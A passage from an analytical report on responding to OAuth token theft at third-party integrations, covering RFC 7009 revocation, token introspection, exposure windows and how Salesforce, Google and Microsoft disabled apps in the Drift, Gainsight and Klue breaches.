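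Responders still need evidence of use to tell customers what they lost. Gong revoked every Klue token, but used the suspicious addresses to work out whose data the thieves might have seen.

### Grants that an administrator may not see

An administrator who checks the company's supplier list will miss any tool that employees signed up for themselves, but the grant may still be easy to find on the platform that issued it. BeyondMachines' *Vercel Discloses Internal System Breach Following Third-Party OAuth Compromise* (2026) told Workspace administrators to filter the app list in Google's admin console by the Context AI client ID and revoke access if it appeared.

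Brokers make exposed grants harder to find. Composio handles some connections through OAuth clients that it manages and others through clients that its customers supply. The platform may list a grant made to a Composio-managed client under Composio's name, which an administrator who knows only the agent may not recognize. Searching for "Composio" would miss grants made to a customer's own client. The administrator needs every client ID involved, and only the broker and its customers can supply a complete set.

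Google's documentation indicates that Workspace administrators can revoke a grant held by an employee's personal account with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, if the employee connected a work Google account. A September 2026 claim says administrators cannot revoke grants held by personal Claude accounts, but the documentation does not support it in this case. The reference for the Directory API, which administrators use to manage users with scripts, describes one command that lists the apps a user has authorized and another that deletes the user's tokens for a chosen app. The second command needs only the user's identity at Google and the app's client ID. Who pays for the Claude account makes no difference, because the grant is in the company's Workspace.

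When Composio tried to revoke tokens for apps that a Workspace administrator had approved, Google refused the request, so Composio had to ask customers to remove those apps in the admin console.

If an employee has copied company files to a private Google account and connected Claude to it, the grant is outside the company's tenant, and only the employee, Anthropic or Google can withdraw it. Administrators may be unable to tell from Google's records whether a grant on a work account serves a personal Claude account or a company one, if both use the same OAuth client. Deleting the employee's tokens for that client would then probably disconnect both, but would not remove anything Claude had already copied into the personal Claude account.

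## Revoking tokens through the OAuth protocol

A vendor that knows which tokens an intruder could have taken can ask each platform to cancel them. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), published by the IETF as RFC 7009, defines a standard web request for this. Salesforce (2011) had described a similar request of its own almost two years earlier.

An app sends the standard revocation request mainly when a user logs out or uninstalls the app, so that no forgotten token stays valid. Lodderstedt and colleagues write that they do not generally intend it as a countermeasure to token theft. A vendor can still use it for that purpose, but some design choices that suit one user logging out cause problems when a thief holds thousands of tokens.

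### What the vendor sends

A request to revoke one refresh token looks roughly like this:

```
POST /oauth2/revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: login.platform.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Authorization: Basic CLIENT_ID_AND_SECRET

token=THE_REFRESH_TOKEN&token_type_hint=refresh_token
```

The vendor sends the revocation request over an encrypted connection to an address the platform provides. The vendor should get that address from a trustworthy source, because whoever runs a fake one would receive working tokens.

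The `token` field is mandatory and contains the token itself, not a username or customer number. The `token_type_hint` field is optional and only helps the platform find the token faster. If the hint is wrong, the platform must also search its other token types, so a vendor cannot keep a token active by mislabelling it.

The `Authorization` line carries the client ID and client secret. Some services take them in the request body instead. For example, when Google is the client of another company's service, it sends them as two extra fields alongside the token. Apps that run on a user's own device have no secret, so they send only their client ID.

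The platform checks the client's secret and then checks that it issued the token to that client. If either check fails, it refuses the request. The sender therefore needs both the token and the client's credentials, so in practice the sender is usually the vendor. A customer has neither and has to use the platform's settings pages. A vendor that wipes its token store to contain a break-in also destroys the tokens it would need for revocation, so it should first save a copy somewhere the intruder cannot reach.

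Salesforce's 2011 example is looser, since it contains the token but no client credentials. This is less dangerous than it sounds because, as Lodderstedt and colleagues point out, someone with a working token can do much more harm by using it than by revoking it.

A revocation request has no field for "every token issued to this client" or "every token for this tenant", so a vendor has to send at least one request for each grant, and sometimes several.

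### Why an unknown token also gets a success code

The platform returns HTTP status 200, the ordinary code for success, whether it has just revoked the token, had already revoked it, or does not recognise it. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that the app could do nothing useful with an error, and that the purpose of the request is already met if the token is invalid. Okta's *Revoke Tokens*, written for an older version of its login service, adds that an error could reveal whether a guessed token was real.

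A 503 status means the service is temporarily unavailable, so the vendor must assume that the token still exists and try again later. A script that sends thousands of requests needs to record these failures, or it will leave some tokens active.

A vendor can also misinterpret the success code if the platform issues single-use refresh tokens, as Salesforce now does for many apps. Suppose the thief exchanges a stolen refresh token before the vendor's server does. The platform cancels that token and gives the thief a replacement. The vendor then submits its own copy for revocation, receives a 200 response, and records the customer's access as revoked while the thief still holds the replacement. A platform can prevent this by cancelling the whole grant whenever someone presents a used token, but RFC 7009 does not require it to.

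According to Salesforce's *Revoking OAuth Tokens*, an invalid token produces an error with status 400. This departure from the standard is useful because a vendor that gets the error for a token it believed was active has reason to suspect that someone else used it first. Okta advises testing a revocation by making a real request with the token. This is sound advice, but the test cannot detect a replacement token that only the thief has.

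### Which other tokens stop working

Under RFC 7009, a platform must let apps revoke refresh tokens and should let them revoke access tokens. If an app revokes a refresh token, a platform that supports both should also revoke every access token issued under the same grant. If an app revokes an access token, the platform may also revoke the matching refresh token.

Revoking a refresh token on Salesforce or Okta also revokes its access tokens, but revoking an access token leaves the refresh token valid. On these platforms, a vendor that revokes only the access token does very little to stop a thief who also has the refresh token and the client secret, because the thief can immediately get a new access token.

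Rules vary among other services. According to MyFitnessPal's *Revoking Tokens*, a guide for companies that connect to the diet-tracking app, revoking either the access token or the refresh token cancels the other. According to *Revoke Token*, from the email service Resend, revoking a refresh token ends the whole grant, but nobody can revoke an access token by itself.

Espressif's *OAuth token revocation endpoint* describes the least helpful case, the chip maker's cloud service for connected devices. The service revokes only the refresh token it receives, not other tokens from the same login. It ignores access tokens but still returns 200, so a vendor that submitted them in bulk would get a success code for each one without revoking any.

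So a vendor should submit every refresh token it holds, and read each platform's documentation before assuming that this covers the access tokens too.

### Why a revoked access token can keep working

A platform's authorization server issues and revokes tokens, while separate resource servers usually hold the data, such as mail or customer records. A revoked access token stops working only when the resource servers reject it, which depends on how they check tokens.

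Some platforms use self-contained access tokens, which carry their own details and a digital signature. Bertocci's *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* specifies how a resource server checks a common type. The resource server confirms that the right authorization server issued the token, that the token is meant for this resource server, that the signature is valid, and that the token has not expired. It can do this without contacting the authorization server, and none of the steps involves checking whether the token has been revoked. The thief's token therefore works until it expires, and for a few minutes longer if the resource server allows for inaccurate clocks.

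These tokens must have an expiry time, but Bertocci sets no maximum. The sample token in his text would last about 245 days, although he surely meant it only as an illustration. The delay can be serious if a platform chooses a long lifetime, because revoking the refresh token does not shorten it. *Revoking and approving tokens*, Google Cloud's documentation for its API gateway Apigee, states that customers cannot revoke access tokens in this format.

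Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest two remedies, which are for the authorization server to notify the resource servers of each revocation or to issue access tokens that expire quickly. In 2013, they knew of no standard method for sending these notifications. Short lifetimes are simpler, but a thief can still use a stolen token until it expires.

Alternatively, the resource server can check each token it receives with the authorization server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015; RFC 7662) defines a standard way to do this. The resource server sends the token to the authorization server, which returns a short reply that includes an `active` field set to true or false. Before returning true, the authorization server must check whether the token has been revoked. If every resource server makes this check on every request, a revoked token stops working at the next request.

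Asking every time adds a lot of overhead, so resource servers may save the answer and reuse it. Richer warns that a revoked token can keep working until the saved answer expires, and suggests that highly sensitive systems turn this caching off. Platforms that check tokens in other ways have the same problem. Apigee caches tokens for three minutes. *Why does revoking access not work immediately*, from the real-time messaging company PubNub, gives a delay of up to one minute.

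A revocation also takes time to reach every server on a large platform. MyFitnessPal warns partners that it may accept revoked tokens for "a brief period" while the change reaches all its caches and databases. These delays are normally much shorter than the life of a self-contained token, but a vendor that tests a token seconds after revoking it may get a misleading result.

### Four ways to cut off an app

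An alternative to revoking individual tokens is to delete the grant behind them. The vendor can also change its client secret or delete its OAuth client.

Users and administrators normally delete grants through a platform's settings, but some platforms also let the vendor delete them. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for OAuth authorizations* describes separate commands for revoking one token and for deleting the grant. Deleting the grant cancels all the app's tokens for that user and removes the app from the user's list of authorized applications. Both commands require the client's credentials and a valid access token, so a vendor that holds only expired tokens may have to obtain a new one to delete the grant.

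GitHub also lets a vendor swap a valid token for a new one without involving the user. This would spare customers from reconnecting, but if the intruder is still in the vendor's systems, the new token is no safer than the old one, because the vendor receives it immediately.

A single change of client secret affects all of a client's users, but only when their apps next need to refresh a token. *Deleting Applications and Revoking Secrets*, a guide for people who build OAuth services, recommends keeping existing access tokens active after the change. The old secret can no longer be used to refresh them. A thief with a stolen refresh token and the old secret therefore loses access when the current access token expires, while the vendor can keep using the same refresh token with the new secret.

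Creating a new secret may not disable the old one. At Google, both work until the vendor disables the old secret, according to Google's *Manage OAuth Clients*. The overlap lets a vendor update its servers without an outage during a routine change, but after a theft it gives the thief more time to use the old secret.

Deleting the client is the most drastic step available to the vendor. Google then rejects any request that uses the client's access or refresh tokens and stops the app from requesting new authorizations. The vendor can normally restore the client within 30 days but should not count on this. In the support thread *OAuth Client returns 401 deleted_client after restoring deleted Google Cloud Project*, a developer reported that a restored client appeared as active in Google's settings, but token requests still failed because Google treated it as deleted. This is only one person's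 account, but a vendor planning to bring its app back would want to test restoration on a spare client first.

| Action | Who or what it covers | What it stops | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a refresh token | One token, normally for one user | New access tokens from it; often the existing ones too | Self-contained access tokens until they expire; sometimes other tokens from the same login |
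| Delete a grant | One user's permission for one app | All the app's tokens for that user | Other users' grants; self-contained access tokens until they expire |
| Change the client secret and disable the old one | All users of one client | Refreshing by anyone who has only the old secret | Existing access tokens; refresh tokens, for anyone with the new secret |
| Delete the client | All users of one client | All its tokens, and new authorizations | The vendor's other clients, including those on other platforms; self-contained access tokens if resource servers do not check the client |

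The limits in the table may not be exact on every platform. In another support thread, *Multiple OAuth clients in the same Google Cloud project*, a developer described two clients whose tokens seemed linked, so revoking one client's token also cut off the other. A vendor that has registered several products in the same project could disconnect more of them than it intended.

None of these actions affects an API key that a customer pasted into the vendor's settings.

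### Did changing Drift's client keys cancel its tokens?

On 4 September 2025, Clari/Salesloft claimed that rotating Drift's client keys had invalidated all affected tokens. If the keys were client secrets, that claim is stronger than OAuth supports, because replacing a client secret does not normally invalidate existing tokens.

Google's instructions state that existing tokens fail after a vendor deletes a client, but mention no such effect when the vendor disables a client secret. Rai (2023), in *Rotate/reset Google API credentials*, asked Google's advertising-API support team whether a reset would invalidate existing refresh tokens. The team replied with five reasons why a refresh token might expire, none of which was a changed secret. Rai asked again to make sure, but the thread ends without an answer.

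On Google, a stolen access token would probably have kept working for up to an hour after the secret changed. The refresh token would have remained valid, but a thief with only the old secret could not have used it. This made little practical difference, because Google and Salesforce had both cut off Drift's access a week earlier. The claim matters more for the other platforms Drift could connect to.

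On those platforms, the effect would have depended on how each one handles tokens:

- The claim would be true at once on a platform that cancels a client's tokens whenever its secret changes. It would also be true at once if Salesloft had replaced the whole client and the platform rejected the old client's tokens, as Apigee does when someone revokes a client ID.
- It would become true after a short delay, often about an hour, where access tokens expire quickly and every refresh requires the secret.
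- It would be false where access tokens last for months or have no expiry date, because a thief who holds one never needs the secret.

The new secrets also had to be out of the intruder's reach, and they may not have been, since the intrusion may have lasted until 5 September. Salesloft may also have revoked tokens separately while Drift was offline. Outsiders cannot confirm that changing the keys was enough without knowing which platforms Salesloft meant and what it did on each. A customer with a Drift connection elsewhere had good reason to delete the grant as well.

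### Adding up the exposure window

The exposure window runs from the theft of a token until the last platform stops accepting it or anything derived from it. For one platform, the longest it can last is the sum of five periods:

*Exposure window = detection + decision + sending + propagation + remaining access-token life*

Detection lasts from the theft until somebody notices it. Decision is the time the vendor or platform then takes to work out what to revoke and begin. Sending is the time it takes to send all the requests, and propagation is the delay while caches expire and the change reaches every server. The last period applies to access tokens that the platform cannot cancel. It can last a full token lifetime, because a thief may obtain a new access token just before the refresh token stops working. It is zero on a platform that checks every access token with the authorization server.

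When an integration connects to several platforms, the vendor can revoke tokens on all of them at the same time. The total exposure window is then as long as the longest window on any one platform, so one forgotten platform can keep it open long after the vendor has revoked the tokens on the others.

In the Drift case, the first two periods were by far the longest, together taking at least twelve days for Salesforce and nineteen for Google. Two extra hours for sending requests and waiting for tokens to expire would have added less than 1% to the Salesforce time.

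They would have prolonged the Klue thefts, which apparently lasted about a day, by roughly 8%. As vendors and platforms get better at detecting thefts, the time they take to revoke tokens will matter more.

### Revoking 28,000 grants

A hypothetical vendor has 700 customers, and 40 users at each have let its sales agent connect to their mailboxes. If each grant has one refresh token, the vendor has to send 700 × 40 = 28,000 revocation requests, which takes about 47 minutes at ten requests a second. If the platform uses self-contained access tokens that last an hour, a thief could keep reading the last mailbox for up to an hour and 47 minutes after the vendor begins, plus any propagation delay.

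The rate of ten requests a second is an assumption. At one a second, the requests would take nearly eight hours, and at a hundred a second, less than five minutes. RFC 7009 requires platforms to protect the revocation endpoint against floods of requests, so a vendor that suddenly sends thousands may run into a limit. The vendor would do better to ask each platform about its limit before a breach.

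The number of requests also depends on the kind of grant and the platform's software. If one administrator at each customer had connected a shared Salesforce account, the vendor would have only 700 refresh tokens to revoke, which would take 70 seconds at the same rate. If every user had connected twice and each connection needed its own request, the vendor would have to send 56,000 requests, which would take about 93 minutes. */oauth2/token/revoke*, in ForgeRock's documentation for its login software, warns that tokens from different grants need separate calls. In Connect2id's software, revoking any one token cancels, by default, all the tokens that the app holds for that user.

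Some systems can revoke tokens in bulk. On Apigee, an API's operator can revoke them by app or by user. RubyDoc.info's *Github::Client::Authorizations::App#delete* documents a library command that revokes all of an app's GitHub tokens at once, but GitHub's current reference lists only commands for one token or one user's grant. A vendor whose emergency script relies on an old library should check that the command still works.

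The vendor can shorten the exposure by disabling the old client secret before it sends the first request. A thief who cannot get the new secret can then no longer renew any of the stolen access tokens. The 28,000 requests still take 47 minutes, but the tokens are already expiring during that time, so the longest possible exposure after the vendor acts falls from an hour and 47 minutes to about an hour.

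In this order, the vendor's own servers cannot refresh tokens or authenticate the revocation requests until they have the new secret. After a theft, a short outage is easier to accept than another 47 minutes of access for the thief, especially since the vendor is about to disconnect those customers anyway. The vendor should still send all the revocation requests, because a refresh token left valid becomes usable again if the new secret leaks.

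## Disabling an app across all of a platform's customers

A platform can disable an app by stopping its OAuth client from working in every tenant at once, whether or not the vendor and its customers agree. This takes one decision because all the app's grants belong to that client, whereas a vendor with 28,000 grants to cancel may have to send 28,000 requests.

### Delisting, revoking and disabling

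Companies and reporters often confuse three different actions when they describe a cutoff. Delisting removes an app from the platform's marketplace, so new customers can no longer install it from there, but existing installations and any stolen tokens keep working. Revoking the app's tokens ends that access, but the platform will issue new ones if an administrator reconnects the app. Disabling the client stops the platform from issuing the app any tokens, for both existing and new customers.

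Customers could still reconnect Drift after it was delisted and its tokens were revoked, until Salesforce disabled the connection eight days later.

Satter, writing for Reuters in November 2025, reported that Salesforce had "revoked all active access" to applications from Gainsight, which makes software for managing relationships with existing customers. ITPro's *Salesforce customers face second third-party incident this year with Gainsight breach* quoted a Salesforce advisory that mentioned revoking all active tokens and temporarily removing the apps from AppExchange. PYMNTS's *Salesforce Disables Connections to Gainsight-Published Applications Amid Investigation of Data Breach* reported that Salesforce had also disabled the connection, so customers could not link the apps to their tenants again until further notice. A customer who read only the first two accounts might have expected to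 reconnect straight away, as Drift's customers had been able to do in August.

### What each platform can switch off

On Salesforce, a customer's administrator can block an app in one tenant and unblock it later. According to Salesforce's documentation for an earlier release, the "Uninstall" button removes only the rules that the tenant had set for the app, so users can still reach it with fewer restrictions. Salesforce's *Manage Current OAuth Connected App Sessions* treats revoking an app's sessions and blocking the app as separate actions.

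An administrator cannot use "Unblock" to reverse a cutoff imposed by Salesforce. Salesforce (2025) told customers they could not connect through any Salesloft app until further notice, and it used almost the same words about Klue the following June. In the Gainsight case, Salesforce also revoked the existing tokens. Its Klue notice mentions only the disabled connection, but Klue had already revoked its own credentials.

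Google can also act on the tokens, the client or both. Google's *OAuth 2.0 Policies* warn developers that a refresh token can stop working at any time, for instance because Google purges it to protect users. When Google blocks a client, people signing in through it see the error "401 disabled_client", according to Google help text that a developer quoted in the forum thread *The OAuth client was deleted*. If an app has broken Google's policies, Google tells users that only the developer can fix the problem. In the Drift case, Google acted on both the tokens and the connection.

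Entra, Microsoft's login system for organisations, keeps a record of the vendor's app, called a service principal, in each customer's tenant. Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* lists four ways to stop an app. Microsoft can disable it in every tenant, and the vendor can deactivate or delete it in every tenant. A customer's administrator can turn off sign-in to the app, but only in their own tenant.

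After Microsoft disables an app, Entra stops issuing and refreshing tokens for it, but existing access tokens remain valid until they expire, according to Microsoft's *Protect against consent phishing*. The same is true when a vendor deactivates its app. The remaining tokens usually expire within an hour, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Deactivating an Entra ID Application* (2026).

Administrators can sometimes end the access sooner. Some Microsoft 365 services use continuous access evaluation, which rechecks a token's validity in near real time. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a command that marks an app's service principal as compromised, so that Entra revokes its access before the token expires. The command works only on tokens with a field showing that they support these checks. Office 365 for IT Pros found the field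 in tokens for one of Microsoft's own tools, and left open whether other companies' apps would adopt it. The command also covers only one tenant, so a vendor's 700 customers would each have to run it.

Customers cannot override Microsoft's cutoff or delete the disabled app's record from their tenants. Microsoft keeps the record there so that nobody can add the app again.

A vendor's own deactivation is easier to undo because anyone listed as an owner of the app can reactivate it. An intruder who controlled an owner's account could therefore switch the app back on. Microsoft advises removing the owners before deactivating the app, so that only senior administrators can reactivate it.

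Less is public about Slack. In *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs*, a running series of updates for Gainsight's customers, Krempges (2025) announced on 18 December that the Slack apps for Gainsight's main product were "re-enabled and re-listed". Slack had presumably disabled and delisted them, but the announcement does not cover what happened to their existing tokens.

| Who acts | Live access tokens | New tokens and new consent | Can a customer override it? |
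|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce disables an app's connection | Salesforce also revoked them for Gainsight | Blocked in all tenants | No |
| Google disables a client | Google revoked them as a separate step for Drift Email | Blocked for all users of the client | No |
| Microsoft disables an app in Entra | Stay valid until they expire, usually within an hour | Blocked in all tenants | No |
| The vendor deactivates its own app in Entra | Stay valid until they expire, usually within an hour | Blocked in all tenants | No |
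| A customer's administrator blocks an app on Salesforce | Stop working in that tenant | Blocked in that tenant | Yes, by unblocking it |

To stop a thief, a platform should both disable the client and revoke its tokens. If it only revokes the tokens, customers can reconnect to a vendor that may still have an intruder in its systems. If it only disables the client, live access tokens may keep working for a while.

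Disabling an app works better against stolen tokens than against malicious apps. Microsoft reports a phishing campaign in which attackers used OAuth apps to redirect government and public-sector workers to hostile sites. Microsoft disabled the apps it had found, but related activity continued. Attackers who register their own apps can register more. A thief who holds Gainsight's tokens can't get around the block by registering a new app, because those tokens belong to Gainsight's client and won't work with another.

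### How much evidence a platform needs

Salesforce disabled Gainsight's app for every customer after identifying only three affected tenants. It had detected requests that used the app but came from internet addresses outside Gainsight's approved list, according to Krempges, in the archive of *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQS* (2025). When Salesforce cut off the app, no one had established whether the intruder had taken data or how they had obtained the tokens.

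Salesforce's Klue notice, which Martin reproduces in *OAuth Hacks Return*, was similarly cautious. It said that unusual activity "may have resulted in unauthorized access" to some customers' data. Salesforce apparently disables an app on reasonable suspicion, without waiting for proof of theft.

Microsoft's published procedure for suspicious apps requires a confirmed violation of the terms of service. Administrators, users or Microsoft's own researchers flag an app, and Microsoft reviews it and disables it after confirming the violation. Each customer's tenant then shows the app's status as "DisabledDueToViolationOfServicesAgreement". This procedure is meant for apps that trick people into giving consent. It fits a hacked vendor poorly, because the vendor may have broken no rule and waiting to confirm a violation would give the attacker more time.

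### What the contract allows

Google's terms for developers give it almost complete freedom to disable an app. It may suspend an app's access without notice if it reasonably believes that the developer is violating the terms (Google, 2021). A breached vendor could dispute the violation, because the terms require "commercially reasonable efforts" to protect users' information and a theft can happen despite such efforts. But Google also reserves the right to end a developer's access at any time and for any reason, without liability, so it does not have to prove a violation.

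A vendor is also unlikely to get much compensation under Google's terms. As far as the law permits, Google excludes liability for lost profits and limits any claim to what the vendor paid for the API in the previous six months, which is zero if the vendor paid nothing. Customers are in an even weaker position, because the terms expressly give no rights to third parties.

Google's OAuth policies promise developers reasonable advance notice if Google stops offering a service or makes a material change that harms their use of it. The policies make an exception for urgent situations, including security problems and the prevention of abuse, and a mass theft of tokens would almost certainly count as one.

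The law could still limit what Google does under these terms. California law governs disputes, which go to the courts of Santa Clara County, and the contract lets either side seek an injunction. A vendor could therefore ask a judge to order Google to restore its access, but it would have to explain why Google may not use a right that the vendor accepted in writing.

Salesforce said it cut off Klue to protect its customers and cited no legal duty. In an alert about Gainsight, FINRA told brokerage firms to look for bulk exports and replace any passwords or keys stored in Salesforce fields that Gainsight could access. FINRA oversees those firms but not Salesforce, so its advice did not bind the platform.

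### Who hears first

Salesforce told Gainsight about the suspicious activity on the afternoon of 19 November 2025, Pacific time, and Gainsight's customers lost their connections at about the same time. (PYMNTS dates the cutoff to 20 November, which may only reflect the time difference.) In its first public message, Gainsight said it was investigating connection failures. It explained later that Salesforce had revoked the connector's access. Gainsight's status page staff seem to have learned of the failures before they knew the cause, much as Salesloft's had in August.

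Gainsight also had to respond without much of the evidence. By that evening Salesforce had named three tenants but had not supplied the addresses and program names needed to identify the intruder's requests. Gainsight was still asking for them on the morning of 21 November. Salesforce published a list of them that day and gave Gainsight a longer list of affected customers.

A platform has good reason to revoke an app's tokens before explaining why to the vendor. An intruder who can read the vendor's mail or chat may see an advance warning and rush to copy as much data as possible before the cutoff. This risk ends once the tokens are revoked, so it does not justify withholding the evidence afterwards.

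Platforms can also notify customers without going through the vendor. When Microsoft disables an app, it emails an administrator in each organisation where a user had consented to it. It did this after discovering a campaign in December 2022 in which fraudsters posed as legitimate companies to get a "verified publisher" badge for their apps. Microsoft's *Threat actor consent phishing campaign abusing the verified publisher process* (2023) gives the emails' subject line, in which Microsoft asked administrators to review the suspicious application it had disabled in their tenant. Google's terms likewise allow it to tell account owners directly that a developer has lost access.

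A vendor can also arrange to receive automatic notices. Google's Cross-Account Protection service, for example, can notify an app when a user's token has been revoked. Without such notices, the vendor may find out only when its requests start to fail.

### How far the cutoff reaches

A platform also has to choose what to disable, and platforms made three different choices in the main cases. In June 2026 Salesforce disabled one app, Klue Battlecards. In August 2025 it first disabled Drift, then everything else Salesloft published, and that November it disabled all of Gainsight's applications from the start. Google went further in Gainsight's case and chose what to disable by web address.

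Salesforce disconnected five Gainsight products: the main customer-success product, Customer Communities, Northpass, Skilljar and Staircase. Gainsight said the next day that it had no indication of a problem in any product except the main one. CrowdStrike later examined the other four and a sixth product, PX. It found no sign of the intruder in any of them and confirmed that they were separate from the main product's systems.

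Mandiant had reached a similar conclusion about Salesloft's main product, which means that Salesforce twice disconnected products in 2025 that investigators later cleared. That doesn't make the decisions wrong, because investigators needed time to establish that the products were separate. Mandiant's findings on Salesloft came nine days after the wider cutoff, and Gainsight announced its results nearly three weeks after losing its connection. If Salesforce had wrongly assumed the products were separate, the thief would have had that time to use the other products.

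Google used callback addresses to identify which OAuth clients to disable. A callback address is the web address, registered by the vendor, where Google sends the user's browser back after the user consents. Krempges reported that by 26 November Google had disabled clients with callback addresses like gainsightcloud.com.

Matching clients by callback domain is a sensible way to find those that a vendor has registered under different names or in different projects. Google lets developers use only callback domains that they own or have permission to use, so clients that share a domain probably belong to the same vendor. But the method also catches clients that have nothing to do with the stolen tokens. Some Gainsight customers could no longer use "Sign in with Google" to log in to Gainsight itself, and Gainsight offered to help them set up SAML, another login standard.

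A platform that disables only one app may miss another that uses the same token store. Disabling everything under the vendor's name can cut off products with separate systems, including some the vendor acquired from other companies. Searching by callback domain finds clients that a list of published apps might omit, but disabling them can also stop people from logging in. The safest approach is probably to disable apps broadly at first, then restore each product as soon as someone can show that its tokens were stored separately.

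### Should a platform act alone?

The main argument for unilateral action is that the platform can see every tenant, while the vendor may see nothing of what a thief does with copied tokens. Gainsight told customers that its own logs would be of little use for investigating the suspicious activity and that they should rely on Salesforce's. When Mandiant finished its work, it reported no evidence of an active intruder in the logs of Gainsight's main product. If Salesforce had waited for Gainsight to confirm a break-in, it might have waited indefinitely.

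The growing list of victims also supports a cutoff for all customers. Each stolen token worked in only one tenant, so Salesforce could have revoked access for just the three tenants it first identified. But it found more affected tenants within two days, and under that approach their tokens would have stayed valid until Salesforce noticed the misuse.

Supporters can also point to speed, because a platform can disconnect every tenant at once, but someone must first notice the theft and decide to act. Response times have varied. Salesforce acted against Gainsight the day it warned the company, but did not disable Drift and Klue until days after the first revocations. Google took nearly three weeks to cut off Drift Email.

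Opponents object that customers lose a service they pay for and have no say. A customer might have examined its own logs, found nothing, and preferred to accept the risk. It might also have restricted the app to the vendor's known internet addresses, as Clari advises in Clari/Salesloft's security notices. That restriction would probably have stopped the requests that Salesforce detected in the Gainsight case, since they came from addresses outside the approved list. It would not stop an intruder who sent requests through the vendor's own servers.

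Leaving the choice to customers can go wrong. In the Drift breach, Salesloft urged them to reconnect while the intruder may still have been in its systems. Customers can make this decision for themselves only if they know how the intruder got in and whether the vendor has closed the gap, and in the first days of a breach, usually nobody can tell them. Their objection to the shutdown becomes much stronger once those facts are available and the app is still off.

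Vendors complain instead that they have nowhere to appeal. In early December Gainsight told customers that it expected to be back within days but could not promise a date, because the decision was up to Salesforce. Gainsight did win a later dispute, after finding in January 2026 that Salesforce was making customers renew the connection every 30 days, even when they used it constantly. Gainsight argued that its connector already replaced its refresh tokens regularly, and Salesforce dropped the rule two weeks after Gainsight had told customers about it.

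Gainsight credited "extensive technical and executive-level discussions" for the change. A start-up with 50 customers might have the same technical argument but no access to Salesforce's executives.

The suspicion that a platform might use a security incident to hurt a competitor is harder to test. Google reminds developers in its terms that it may build competing products, and the same terms let it end their access for any reason. A platform could abuse such terms, but the main cases offer little sign that one did. Salesforce's investment arm had put money into Klue, as Martin notes, so Salesforce had a financial reason to keep Klue in business when it disabled Klue's app. Salesforce also restored the connections of Gainsight and Salesloft's main product after outside investigators had reported. In their notices to customers, neither vendor accused Salesforce of bad faith, but a vendor waiting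 for permission to reconnect has good reason not to criticize the platform.

On this evidence, platforms are right to act alone in the first hours, when the vendor cannot vouch for its own systems and a mistaken cutoff can be reversed. The case for acting alone weakens as days pass, because the platform is then judging its own cutoff on evidence the vendor may not have seen. Salesforce could easily have answered part of that criticism by sending Gainsight the suspicious addresses on the first evening, when every stolen token was already useless.

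## Weighing fast revocation against the breakage it causes

Customers of Salesloft's main product lost their Salesforce connection for ten days, though in hindsight it could have stayed on. A platform that revokes access on suspicion has to weigh how likely a theft is against what the cutoff will break and for how long.

### What Salesloft's customers lost

Salesloft's main product keeps its own copy of a customer's Salesforce records, so much of it still ran without the connection. Salespeople could follow their cadences (planned sequences of calls and emails), phone buyers, send mail and book meetings. The losses that Clari/Salesloft listed for customers were in the exchange of data:

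- Salesloft no longer logged calls, emails and other activities in Salesforce.
- Nobody could import records from Salesforce, whether by hand, through a scheduled report or with the browser extension.
- Changes to leads, contacts, accounts and sales opportunities did not pass in either direction.
- Automation rules that depended on a change in a Salesforce field did not run.
- The deals and forecasting pages showed an out-of-date dashboard or a setup screen.

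Salesloft's AI agents, which research accounts and draft emails, kept using data from the last synchronization. That let salespeople keep working, but an agent's summary looks much the same whether the record is current or a week old, so some users may not have noticed that the data was out of date.

As a workaround, customers could load contacts into Salesloft from a spreadsheet, from data suppliers such as ZoomInfo, or from Gmail and Outlook. These routes did not send data to Salesforce, so a company that wanted its Salesforce records kept current had to enter the activities there itself or wait.

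### What Gainsight's customers lost

Gainsight's main product depends on Salesforce more heavily. On 20 November 2025, Gainsight's community lead listed the affected functions in *Salesforce–Gainsight Connected App Incident* (revathimenon, 2025). They included data syncs, renewal tracking, any rule or report that used Salesforce data, and Journey Orchestrator, which runs automated email and survey programmes for a company's customers. Work that used only Gainsight's own data was supposed to continue.

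Rules with no link to Salesforce also failed at first, and Gainsight had to issue a fix on 20 November, according to Krempges. Programmes that did not use Salesforce data returned the next morning. Gainsight's software had also switched off any rule that failed five times in a row. Those rules would have stayed off even after the connection came back, so Gainsight reactivated them for all customers.

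The first list told customers that they could still log in through Salesforce, which was either wrong or soon out of date. By that afternoon in California, Gainsight was reporting that this route was unavailable, according to Pingoru's *Salesforce Connection Restoration* (2025), a copy of Gainsight's status log. Users could log in to Gainsight directly, but only after their administrator had enabled it.

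Customers' staff could type new sales leads directly into Salesforce and record emails by copying them to a special address. For urgent jobs, Gainsight suggested that customers load their data into Amazon's S3 storage service by some other means and point their rules there. This suited only companies with engineers to spare, and it was not entirely dependable. On 4 December, after about a day's notice, Gainsight deactivated S3 connections whose access keys customers had not changed since before January 2025, a precaution its outside investigators had advised.

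Some of the missed data was easy to recover. According to Pingoru's *Gainsight PX incident* (2025), Gainsight could replay events from PX, its product for tracking how people use software, once the connection returned. Calls recorded in Gong were harder to recover because that integration fetched only calls from the previous four hours. Gong had paused its connection to Gainsight by 22 November, and in late November Gainsight was still working out how to recover the missed calls.

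### The Google sign-in failure

Google cut off OAuth clients by callback domain, which locked some people out of Gainsight entirely because "Sign in with Google" also relies on an OAuth client with a callback address. Gainsight had said a few days earlier that the evidence pointed only to its Salesforce connection, so Google caused these users serious disruption on a fairly weak suspicion.

To switch to SAML, as Gainsight suggested, a customer had to set it up in its own login system and open a support ticket. Its IT administrator and Gainsight administrator then had to join a call with Gainsight's staff. Krempges posted these instructions on the evening of 26 November, the day before US Thanksgiving, and offered calls from 1 to 3 December. A customer that needed the call and had no other way to log in would have waited at least four days.

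Gainsight described those affected as a "small subset" of customers. On 1 December it advised everyone who used Google sign-in to switch to SAML, including those who could still log in.

### An illustrative decision rule

Suppose a platform suspects that someone has stolen an integration's tokens and expects to know for certain in *D* hours. It can cut the integration off now or wait. Let *p* be the chance that the tokens are stolen, *h* the hourly loss if they are, *c* the hourly cost of an outage, and *T* the length of the outage in hours.

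If the tokens are stolen, the platform must cut off the integration whether it acts now or waits, so the outage does about the same harm either way. Waiting also lets the thief keep using them for *D* hours, which adds an expected harm of *p·h·D*.

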